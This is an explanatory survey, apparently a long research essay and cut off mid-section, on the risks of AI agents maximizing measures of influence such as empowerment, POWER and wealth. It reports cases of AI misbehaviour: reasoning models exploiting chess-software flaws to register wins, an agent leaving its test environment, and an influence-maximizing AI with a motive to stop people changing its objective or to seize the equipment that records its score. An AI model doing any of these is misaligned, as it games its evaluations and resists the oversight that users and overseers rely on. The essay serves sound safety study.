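# What goes wrong when an agent maximizes a general measure of influence: empowerment, power and wealth

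## The measures of influence and the reasons for maximizing them

Some proposals for safe artificial intelligence would have an AI system gather influence now, for itself or for the people it serves, and leave the decision about how to use it until later. This is attractive because nobody has to write down human values first. But to tell when influence has increased, the system needs an influence measure, which is a number that expresses how much an agent can affect the future, whatever the agent's goals are. The usual candidates are empowerment, which comes from information theory; power, which reinforcement learning researchers have turned into a formula; and wealth.

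*The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, sets out much of the reasoning behind the proposal. Suppose that an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with what people want, controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%. It is not obvious that humans would end up with at least 99% of what the universe has to offer, because the AI can work directly towards a definite goal, whereas people do not yet know what they want in the long run. The strategy-stealing assumption is that this gives the AI no lasting advantage. For any strategy it might use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has a counterpart that captures a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence that its holders can decide how to use later. For example, if an unaligned AI finds a way to make money, an aligned AI can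 copy the method exactly and send the proceeds to a different bank account.

Christiano also gives a reason for treating influence as the main thing to compete for. Choices made today hardly change what is physically achievable in the long run, since astronomical events take billions of years and our decisions move the date of space settlement by decades. Extinction aside, these choices instead change how much weight different preferences carry. He does not think this assumption is strictly true, and lists eleven ways it could fail, but he considers it a good enough approximation to act on.

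### The symmetry argument

The 99-to-1 example relies on a theorem by Jessica Taylor, in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, each player submits an action and receives a nonnegative share, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric if swapping players together with their actions just swaps their shares. Taylor proves that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for any whole number k above 1, can obtain at least (k − 1)/k of the shares in expectation, given the policies of everyone else.

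The proof gives the coalition a strategy. Suppose there are 100 players, one unaligned AI and 99 human groups of the same size. Each human group independently draws its action from the same probability distribution that the AI uses. The players are then interchangeable, so each expects a 1/100 share, and the 99 groups together expect 99/100. This holds whatever the environment is like, so the coalition does not need good advance guesses about which resources will matter, and its members do not need to coordinate with one another any better than the AI coordinates with itself. A stronger guarantee cannot be proved in general, because a commenter on the post found games in which coalitions of just under two thirds of the players cannot get more than half.

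Copying requires the majority to know its rival's policy. Taylor adds that the majority also needs some way to translate the policy to its own situation, because the best way to gain resources depends on an agent's situation, and it is unclear how to infer a general strategy from another agent's behaviour. More important for the present question is the assumption that players compete for shares of a single divisible quantity that everybody can count, because outside the game somebody has to define that quantity.

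In a comment beneath Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that an AI which respects its user's short-term wishes will plan badly for the long term. Christiano replied that the wish he had in mind was more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". He added that a user may be unable to tell which resources will help and still want the AI to accumulate them. He expected the AI to learn how to value resources through training, and he proposed no formula. Still, an AI that follows this instruction has to rank outcomes by the influence they bring, and any such ranking is an influence measure, even if its designers never wrote it down.

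### Empowerment

Researchers in robotics and artificial life became interested in influence for a different reason. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a utility function that would suit any organism or robot without being redesigned for each task. They observed that chimpanzees compete for status, people and states strive for money and power, and players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available. All of them prefer situations in which they could do many different things if they wanted to. They suggest that seeking such situations is a good rule of thumb for an agent that does not know what to do.

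To make this precise they treat the agent's actions as messages that travel through the world and arrive at the agent's own sensors. Let A be the action and S the later sensor reading. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the entropy of the reading (the average uncertainty about it, in bits) and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. Empowerment is the largest value that this quantity can take over all ways of choosing actions:

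E = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

In information theory, this maximum is the capacity of a communication channel. The simplest case is an agent with k actions, each of which always leads to a different result. The action then determines the result, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information equals H(S). This entropy is greatest when all k results are equally likely, where it equals log₂ k bits. Eight such actions give 3 bits, but a hundred actions that all produce the same reading give 0 bits, because the agent has no perceptible control. Noise also lowers the score. A two-way switch that ends up in the wrong position one time in ten scores about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a reliable switch.

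Most applications measure empowerment over sequences of n actions that the agent fixes in advance, and use only the sensor reading at the end. Klyubin and colleagues calculate it for an agent on an infinite grid that can step to any of four neighbouring cells or stay where it is. The agent can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, about 5.93 bits, wherever it stands. They then add a box that the agent can push. If the sensor registers the box's position, every combination of agent position and box position counts as a separate outcome, and empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box. If the sensor doesn't register the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent can still push the box.

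The choice of sensor is thus part of the definition of empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects which components of the future state count. Other versions omit the sensor and measure the information that reaches the state of the world itself.

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes empowerment as local (an agent can compute it from the dynamics of its own surroundings), universal (one formula covers money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's rank and the sugar around a bacterium) and independent of any task. The chapter treats empowerment as a proxy for preparedness. Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open, and they don't need to work out how their lives might go with and without one to decide this. The chapter also notes that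 an agent that maximizes empowerment will not go to a state somebody wants it to reach if that state is not a highly empowered one.

Because its formula takes a maximum, empowerment measures what an agent could do, which may be far from what it does. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers and colleagues (2024) introduced a variant called effective empowerment. It is the mutual information between an agent's present action and the state at a randomly drawn later time, under the policies the agents actually follow, with no maximum over policies. An agent that faces eight doors and always takes the first has 3 bits of empowerment but no effective empowerment, because an action that never varies carries no information.

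### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin with goals instead of information. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state it visits. A reward function R assigns a reward to every state and represents one possible goal. V*_R(s, γ) is the most reward that an agent can expect to collect from state s when it pursues that goal as well as possible and multiplies the worth of a reward by γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. Given a probability distribution D over reward functions, the definition is

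POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the average over goals drawn from D. (Capital letters distinguish the formal quantity from power in the ordinary sense.) The reward at s itself drops out because the agent has no control over where it starts. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a terminal state, such as one after shutdown, has POWER 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose between two states and remain in the better one has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. With k such states, POWER is k/(k + 1). POWER and empowerment both increase with the number of options, but at different rates. Going from 100 options to 200 adds one bit of empowerment and raises POWER from about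 0.990 to 0.995.

Empowerment also requires a choice of horizon n, and Turner and colleagues give an example in which the score keeps alternating between even and odd n. In another of their examples, two states have equal empowerment at every horizon but different POWER, because one gives the agent more control over the path it takes. However, POWER depends on the choice of D. If D puts all its weight on the goal of being shut down, the terminal state has the highest POWER.

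POWER is also defined for an agent that pursues each goal perfectly. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy available to the reader picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a second version, which replaces the best possible policy with the best one the agent knows of. This change resembles the step from empowerment to effective empowerment, except that the agent in this version still adapts its behaviour to each goal.

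The paper's main theorem is probably the best formal support for treating influence as a substitute for unknown goals. In environments with certain symmetries, which include many where somebody can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. But in one small environment from the appendix, the action that leads to a state with POWER 3/4 is best for only a third of the goals, while the action that leads to a state with POWER 2/3 is best for two thirds. More POWER is useful for many goals, but an agent that always moves towards more of it will often take a detour.

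Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine features of both measures. They object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals, which they regard as a key aspect of power. Their measure of a person's power is log₂ of the sum, over all possible goals, of C^ζ, where C is roughly the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. They estimate C from a model of how people actually behave, including their mistakes. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 (they suggest 2), so that goals the person can reliably attain count for more than unlikely ones. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, the same as in the simplest case of empowerment.

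### Wealth

Wealth is command over goods at market prices. If a person holds a quantity q of each good at price p, their wealth W is the sum of p × q over all the goods, and they can exchange these holdings for any other bundle that costs no more than W. The affordable bundles correspond to the reachable states in empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues include money among their motivating examples for this reason, and Turner and colleagues introduce their definition with the phrase "money is power".

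Wealth has practical advantages as a measure of influence. One can read an account balance without modeling an agent's possible futures, and wealth is easier to transfer to another person than a good position in a maze. Christiano's bank-account example depends on wealth being transferable. Wealth also fits Taylor's game better than the other measures do, because dividing each person's holdings by the total gives shares that add up to one. Bits of empowerment do not work this way. Everyone's empowerment can rise or fall at once, while a theorem about shares protects only a proportion of whatever total exists.

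### Estimates for language-model agents

Calculating empowerment exactly requires the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions. This is feasible on a small grid but not for an agent that browses the web and reads and writes text. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) therefore estimates effective empowerment from records of what agents did. Its method, EELMA, first uses a language model to convert each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers. Neural networks then learn to distinguish the observation that actually came later from randomly drawn alternatives, once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The average difference between the scores with and without the action approximates the information that the action carried about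 the later observation.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA on text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also compute the answer directly. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the directly computed values was 0.80 to 0.94. When they varied the wording of the observations in the grid game, a method that counts distinct strings had a root-mean-square error of 0.302 bits, compared with 0.048 bits for EELMA.

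The next experiments used realistic tasks, with models from 2024 and early 2025. On three of the four websites in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, agents with more estimated empowerment also collected more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. On the fourth, a shopping site where the main difficulty was reasoning about prices, there was no relationship, and the correlation over the whole benchmark was 0.39. Qwen2.5 had high estimated empowerment on the Reddit tasks but did them badly. In 40% of its attempts it had left the test environment for outside websites, where it could visit many different states that didn't help with the task. In the retail part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the smaller models had higher estimated empowerment because they invented invalid commands and received a variety of error messages.

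Another experiment tests something closer to what people ordinarily mean by power. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and left the credentials on a hidden page. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.268 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.094 for invalid ones (the approximation can go below zero), although the estimator had no information that logging in mattered. This is good evidence for using the estimate as a monitoring tool, but weaker evidence for using it as an objective, because the agents in all these experiments were trying to complete tasks, not to raise the score. Song and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for empowerment can encourage agents to game the metric.

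### Whose influence the agent maximizes

Each of these measures applies to any agent, so a designer has to choose whose score the AI should raise. The original work on empowerment concerns agents that maximize their own empowerment. Salge and colleagues remark that a score of zero is equivalent to death for such an agent, so the objective gives it a built-in drive to avoid death.

A second line of work has the AI maximize a person's influence. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) trained assistants to increase a human's ability to affect the environment, without information about the human's goals. Myers and colleagues pursue the same aim with effective empowerment, which measures how much the human's actions affect what happens. Training adjusts the robot's policy to increase this measure. For example, the robot might move an obstacle out of the person's way, so that the person's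 next step makes more difference to where they end up.

The argument for this approach is that inferring what people want is difficult, and acting on a slightly wrong inference can do serious harm. Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, their measure, effective empowerment, gives a lower bound on the square of the reward that a person obtains, averaged over possible goals. They assume that the person's goals are spread uniformly over the possible states, that every state is reachable, and that the person chooses better actions more often than worse ones. The result depends most on the first assumption, but real people care a great deal about some states and not at all about most others.

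Christiano's proposal falls between these two cases. The AI accumulates the resources, and for a time it may hold the money or run the company, but its user is meant to stay in control of the proceeds. Experiments on agents that maximize their own influence are relevant to the AI's accumulation, and experiments on assistants are relevant to the user's control.

### Three tests of neutrality

Gathering influence first makes sense only if the measure of influence leaves open the questions that people meant to postpone. An AI that maximizes a measure favoring certain goals has begun to pursue those goals, even if its designers believe they have postponed the choice. A measure is neutral if it does not favor some goals over others, and there are three ways to test for this.

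The most familiar requirement for a measure of influence is neutrality between goals. Heitzig and Potham state as an axiom that a person's power may depend only on how many goals the person can attain and to what degree, not on which goals they are. Someone who can attain three goals out of ten should get the same score whichever three they are. One can test a measure for neutrality by swapping the labels on the goals and checking whether the score changes.

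The second test concerns persons and applies when an objective covers more than one of them. Heitzig and Potham again supply the axiom, which they call anonymity. If one person has 5 bits of power and another has 2, the group's total must stay the same when the two trade places. An objective can satisfy anonymity and still depend on how power is distributed. Theirs rises when power passes from a stronger person to a weaker one, as long as the transfer does not reverse their order, and it applies this rule to everybody alike. An objective that includes some people and leaves others out fails the test, because its value depends on who is included.

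The third test is neutrality between descriptions, which requires two descriptions of the same options to receive the same score. For example, "at (1, 2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same place. Suppose that an agent can reach four rooms and that a careless record lists each room under two names. If the score is the logarithm of the number of names, it rises from 2 bits to 3, although the agent can do nothing new. This test is separate from the first because Heitzig and Potham's axiom for goals takes the list of possible goals as given. A measure can satisfy the axiom for every list and still give a different score when somebody divides the same possibilities into goals differently.

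## Why hard maximization separates a measure from what it stands for

A measure of influence could pass all three tests of neutrality and still be only a stand-in for what people value. People want influence for what they can do with it, but an AI that maximizes the measure pursues only a higher score. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. A Goodhart failure occurs when a measure stops tracking something valued after becoming a target. The danger is greatest under hard maximization, where the agent chooses whatever scores highest, with no limit on how high the score can go or how hard the agent searches.

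### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four kinds of failure, which often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional failure comes from noise. Suppose an AI estimates how much influence each of a thousand plans would give its user, and the estimates contain random errors. The plan with the highest estimate is probably a good one, but its error is probably positive too. If true influence and error are both normally distributed with the same variance, a plan that scores 4 bits above the average will typically deliver only 2 bits above it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, regard this as the easiest kind of failure to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how far to shrink each estimate towards the average. In this example the shrinking does not change the ranking,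 so the plan with the highest estimate is still the best choice.

Extremal failure happens when the search leaves the range in which the measure worked. Someone with twice as much money can usually buy about twice as much. This stops being true for a buyer who wants half the farmland in a country, because the purchases drive up the price. Demski and Garrabrant compare the shift from regressional to extremal failure to the shift from interpolation to extrapolation, and consider extremal failure harder to anticipate. In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) distinguishes two versions. The agent's model may omit a factor that dominates only at the extreme, such as the rising price, or the optimization may change how the system works, as when a government reacts to the purchases by closing the land market.

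Causal failure occurs when a measure is correlated with the thing valued, but raising the measure does not increase the thing valued. Powerful officials receive many requests for meetings, so a full calendar is a sign of influence, but an assistant that fills its user's calendar does not make the user more influential. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example from language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no better.

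In adversarial failure, another agent with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim's example is an electricity market that sets prices with a known optimization procedure. An owner of power plants can time maintenance to move prices in its favour, as Enron legally did. Similarly, a firm that knows an AI is collecting options for its user can sell the AI options that will never be worth anything. Manheim later commented, in a reply to *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, that this category was less clear than the others and needed more work. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see adversarial failure in their 2022 experiments, because their models were too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately. Models are now strong enough to do so. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, told to beat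 a strong chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

### A measure that omits something valued

A measure can also fail when it contains no noise and nobody is trying to exploit it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility U and a cost function C both increase with each attribute. Resources are limited, so only states s with C(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute also has a lower bound. The person gives a robot a proxy for U that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot increases the proxy's value step by step until it can go no higher.

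For example, suppose ten units of resources can go to measured influence, m, or to an unmeasured good, v, such as leisure or wild habitat. True value is √m + √v. At the start, m is 1, v is 4 and five units are unused. A designer then tells an AI to maximize m.

| Measured influence m | Unmeasured good v | Idle units | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 4.24 |
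| 9 | 1 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

While idle units remain, the measure m and the true value v rise together, and anyone who checked would conclude that m was a good target. After (6, 4), m can rise only if v falls. The best division is (5, 5), worth 4.47, so the AI comes very close to the optimum and then keeps going. Each further move reduces v by more than the one before, and moving the last unit lowers it by 0.84, almost twice as much as the previous three moves combined.

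Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is general. If the robot's optimization settles on some final state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If one were above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute and raise the proxy further, so the state would not have been final. Competition between m and v for the same resources is enough to cause this, even if the robot isn't hostile to v.

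Reaching the lower bound isn't always bad for the person overall, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the set of states that are at least that good and achievable with the available resources is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or makes it worse than the chosen level. They prove that compactness holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers the person's utility to any given level, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. In their example of a content recommender, the designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these the proxy included, utility eventually fell below its starting level.

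The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the result depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In one of Neth's examples, utility is x + y, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, neither attribute can go below zero and the proxy is x. Compactness holds, but an agent that starts at (2, 2) and maximizes x raises utility from 4 to about 4.25. Compactness is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a floor. If utility can't fall below some level, every feasible state is at least that good, and the set of these states is unbounded because attributes can keep falling. Yet proxies clearly fail in worlds where things can get only so bad, such as the one in the ten-unit example.

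Neth proposes two conditions instead. Minimal Balance requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some attribute the proxy omits is above its minimum. If this holds, maximizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

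In the example, Minimal Balance holds because the best point is (5, 5). Actual Balance fails from the starting point (1, 4), since the final value of 3.16 is above 3, but it holds from (4, 4), which is worth 4. Hard maximization can therefore benefit people who have little influence and many idle resources, and harm people whose situation is already fairly balanced. Christiano's example, in which humans begin with 99% of the world's resources, is probably closer to the second situation.

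Neth also distinguishes two kinds of loss. The ideal loss compares the end state with the best possible one, and here it is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. The actual loss compares the end state with the starting point, and here it is −0.16, a small gain. If finding out about v and including it in the objective lost less than 1.31, that would be better than maximizing m. The results cover only where the optimization ends, not how soon the decline begins. In the model, only the optimizer changes the world, but in reality other agents and accidents might stop it from driving v to zero.

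Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy repeatedly. At each step, the person picks the attributes whose increase currently matters most and least for a given use of resources, and the robot trades these off while holding all the others fixed. With some further assumptions about U and C, this converges on the best outcome. Neth objects that the person would have to measure every attribute and its importance, and the reason for using a proxy was that this is hard to do. The remedy also requires the robot to leave the person free to change the proxy, which an AI that maximizes its own influence has a motive to prevent.

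### The size and pattern of the errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) take a more statistical approach in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studying how large a measure's errors can get. They write M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. They then study how G changes among the options whose M is in the top fraction α, as α shrinks. The result depends mainly on the tails of the distributions, meaning how quickly very large values become rare. They become rare quickly in a normal distribution, which has thin tails, and more slowly in a power law, which has thick tails and so produces a few enormous values.

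They first assume that ξ is independent of G. If ξ and G are both normal, the correlation between M and G among the selected options weakens very slowly as selection gets stricter, while the average G keeps improving. If G lies between 0 and 1 and ξ has an exponential distribution, the average G improves up to a point and then stays level. If ξ instead follows a power law, the average G first improves and then falls back to that of options picked at random, because an extremely high score is by then almost always due to an enormous error and provides almost no information about G.

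They derive a rule of thumb from the thick-tailed cases for how narrowly to select. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than about the top half of the options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% requires 0.99995. In simple text games, EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with true empowerment. If errors in estimated influence are thick-tailed, estimates of that quality support only mild selection.

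Maier and colleagues summarized these results in October 2025 as a progression. When the goal has a thicker tail than the discrepancy, the Goodhart effect is benign and optimization remains useful. As the discrepancy's tail thickens, the effect becomes weak: the correlation shrinks to zero and more optimization achieves nothing. In the strong form, the correlation turns negative and the expected goal declines, in the worst case without limit. They consider the strong form a plausible default for general-purpose AI because the discrepancy can grow along every dimension that the measure leaves unconstrained. This is an argument about which errors are likely, not a theorem, and Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions.

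The term "benign" comes from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), which uses it more narrowly, for cases in which the correlation falls to zero but the goal still reaches its maximum. The paper also drops the assumption that the error is independent of the goal, which complicates the progression. In one of its examples, the goal has a thin tail, the error has a thick one, and large errors tend to occur where the goal is small. Selecting for the measure then drives the expected goal to zero, its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is thinner.

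The damage depends on how the error relates to the goal, as well as on how thick the error's tail is. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's case with a bounded goal, an independent error can at worst waste the effort of selecting. Their most extreme result, in which the expected goal falls towards minus infinity, requires an error whose tail is thickest for the worst outcomes. For an influence measure, it therefore matters whether the plans with the most exaggerated scores are also the most harmful. This seems likely in at least one case, since taking over the equipment that records influence can raise the score while reducing people's real control. Expressing influence in bits compresses large errors but does not solve the problem, because taking a logarithm leaves the ranking of plans unchanged when outcomes are certain.

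### Catastrophe and limited capability

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to communicate to make hard maximization safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. The designer fixes the objective in advance, without knowing the environment. The agent knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected score. Marklund and colleagues also assume that each outcome's true worth is independent of every other outcome's worth and of which outcomes the agent can bring about.

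Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. Contemporary value is the best an agent can achieve with a policy that reflects no knowledge of the environment or of the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little harm. Primordial value is the best a capable agent can achieve by maximizing an objective containing no information about the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random function of its camera images, for instance, might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Marklund and colleagues expect primordial value to be far lower than contemporary value. They count performance as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

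Their main theorem puts a lower bound on the information about the designer's wishes that a safe objective must contain:

bits needed ≥ D / p.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. D increases with the gap between the safety threshold and the primordial value. (Precisely, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability equal to the threshold and one with probability equal to the primordial value plus half its standard deviation.) Dividing by p accounts for the need for contingency plans. If each safe outcome is attainable only one time in a million, the designer has to specify about a million of them.

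The size of the bound depends on the inputs. With a threshold of 0.5, a primordial level of 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, less than a third of a megabyte, which is no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues have much more extreme values in mind. For a coding agent, they suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. Their argument for expecting catastrophe therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare and hard to reach.

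The result also depends heavily on the independence assumption, under which learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a similar one. A second theorem allows the agent to generalize perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes but not at all between clusters. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain prohibitive, though they leave more realistic kinds of generalization for later work.

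They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, for an agent with a KL penalty for departing from a set of uninformed but harmless policies. For any positive amount of information, however small, there is an objective containing no more than that amount, and a strength of optimization, for which the agent does better than contemporary value. The only condition is that the harmless policies sometimes differ in how good they really are. The theorem doesn't provide a method for finding the objective and strength, or guarantee that the improvement will be large.

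An influence measure that is neutral between goals does badly in this framework because, by design, it contains no information about which goals its designers have. A bank balance, for instance, is an uninformed objective, so an agent that maximizes it can achieve primordial value at best. Empowerment does not fit the theorem exactly, because the theorem requires an objective fixed without knowledge of how the environment works, and the empowerment of a state depends on how the environment works. But the framework is also biased against influence measures, because its outcomes are complete histories whose worth is unrelated to how much influence anyone has in them. This assumption rules out from the start that influence could be useful for getting other things.

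### Whether empowerment is an exception

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI alignment, bases a defence of empowerment on that possibility. Cannell claims that empowerment is about as immune as an objective can be to all four kinds of Goodhart failure. The argument starts from instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as survival and resources. Goodhart failure occurs when, as optimization increases, what an agent does for a proxy diverges from what it would have done for the real goal. But Cannell argues that as optimization increases, the plans for all reasonable goals converge on empowerment. If so, empowerment would be the best available proxy for a goal nobody can write down.

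Cannell grants that a real system has to approximate empowerment, and that the approximation may be open to Goodhart failure. This is a large concession, because estimates of empowerment are as subject to noise and thick-tailed errors as any other estimate. Error messages inflated some of Song and colleagues' estimates even though no agent was trying to raise its score. Empowerment also depends on the choice of sensors and horizon, so there is no single ideal quantity to approximate.

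Goodhart failure can occur even when influence is measured exactly. In the example with ten units, the true value would still fall from 4.45 to 3.16 if m were a perfect measure of influence, because the fall comes from omitting v, and making m more accurate does not add v back.

Cannell could reply that v doesn't need to be in the objective, because people with enough influence can get it later. This has some force as a claim about influence as a means. But the convergence Cannell describes covers only the first part of each plan. In one of Cannell's illustrations, an AI with a crude measure of happiness first empowers itself and then fills the universe with smiling faces. An AI that maximizes a company's stock price also empowers itself first, and then causes hyperinflation. An agent whose final objective is empowerment has no reason to move on from gaining influence, which is why some object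 that it would hoard its options. Even the first part isn't shared by every plan, because Turner and colleagues found that moving towards more POWER is a detour for some goals.

The reply also assumes that people can recover whatever they give up in the meantime. They can use influence to regain land or leisure time, but not to bring back an extinct species or the years spent accumulating that influence.

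Cannell makes a narrower claim that is easier to accept: empowerment is harder to Goodhart than a bundle of currencies or control over matter and energy. A bank balance omits health, knowledge and freedom of movement, but these all affect what a person can do, so a measure of empowerment can reflect them. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a proxy that covers more attributes leaves fewer for the optimizer to drive to their minimum. But people also value things that aren't abilities, such as contentment. Two people with identical options have the same empowerment even if one is content and the other is miserable.

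## How one agent's gain in influence reduces the options of others

An objective can also leave out other people. Suppose an AI assistant maximizes its user's empowerment in a building where there is also a bystander, whose empowerment is not part of the objective. The user and the bystander can each reach 4 rooms, which gives each of them 2 bits of empowerment. The assistant then pushes a heavy box out of one doorway and into another. Now the user can reach 8 rooms, and the bystander can reach only the room they are already in. The user's empowerment has risen from 2 bits to 3, and the bystander's has fallen from 2 bits to 0. The objective still rises by 1 bit, because it leaves out the bystander's loss.

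In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, the bystander's influence is an omitted attribute, and one push reduces it to its lower bound. The problem is more serious the more often actions that give one person more options take options from someone else.

### Games with a fixed total

Conflict is certain when people compete for a fixed total, as they do in Taylor's unit-sum games. Jacob Stavrianos and Alex Turner worked out what this implies for POWER in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021). In their setting each player has a goal, which comes from a distribution that everybody knows, and all the players choose their actions at once. Player i's POWER is the reward that the player could expect by choosing the best action for each possible goal, averaged over those goals, while everyone else keeps to their current strategies:

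POWER(i, σ) = E[max over a of f(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)].

Here t is the player's goal, a is an action, σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies and f is the player's expected reward.

A game is constant-sum if the players' rewards add up to the same total, c, whatever their goals are and whatever they do. Stavrianos and Turner prove that in such a game the players' POWER adds up to at least c. A player's best action is worth at least as much as what the player actually does, so total POWER is at least the total reward the players expect, which is c. The two totals are equal only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

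For example, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins a point if the sides match, and the second wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first player wins every round and has POWER 1. The second loses every round but also has POWER 1, because it could win by showing tails. Their POWER adds up to 2, although there is only one point to win in each round. If both players choose heads or tails at random, neither can expect more than half a point whatever they do, and the sum falls to 1.

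The extra POWER in the first case came from bad play. A player's own strategy does not appear in the formula for that player's POWER, so playing better does not increase it. Better play tends to reduce opponents' POWER, because they can no longer exploit the player's mistakes. Stavrianos concludes that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, and that an agent who gains it then tends to reduce somebody else's.

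The commenter Adam Shimi found this pretty obvious, since in a game that not everyone can win, better play by one side must leave less for the others. Turner replied that it had not been obvious to him. He had expected total POWER in a constant-sum game to stay the same however people played, and at first he did not believe the theorem. Shimi then reread the proof and liked it somewhat more. Another commenter disliked the implication that total POWER is greatest when everyone plays badly, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead.

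Shimi's complaint is fair where it concerns conflict. The scarcity at equilibrium follows directly from the assumption that rewards add up to a constant, and the theorem gives no reason to think that real-world rewards do. The theorem's less obvious result is that imperfect players together can appear to have much more influence than they could ever use at the same time, because each player's score is calculated as if the others will keep making the same mistakes. Measurements made among fallible people may therefore overstate how much influence each of them will have left once a capable optimizer arrives.

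Stavrianos suspects the opposite extreme is a game in which all players have identical rewards, where everyone could have as much POWER as in their best case. Most real situations lie between the two extremes. A follow-up post, *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, proposes several ways to score how closely players' goals agree, such as the covariance of their rewards, but leaves open how these scores relate to the scarcity of POWER.

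### Unrelated goals on a small grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo studied the cases in between by experiment, in a series of posts that ends with *Instrumental convergence* (2022). Their first shared world is a 3-by-3 grid with two simulated agents, a human and an AI. Each can stand on any cell, including the other's, so there are 81 joint positions. A goal assigns every joint position a random reward between 0 and 1.

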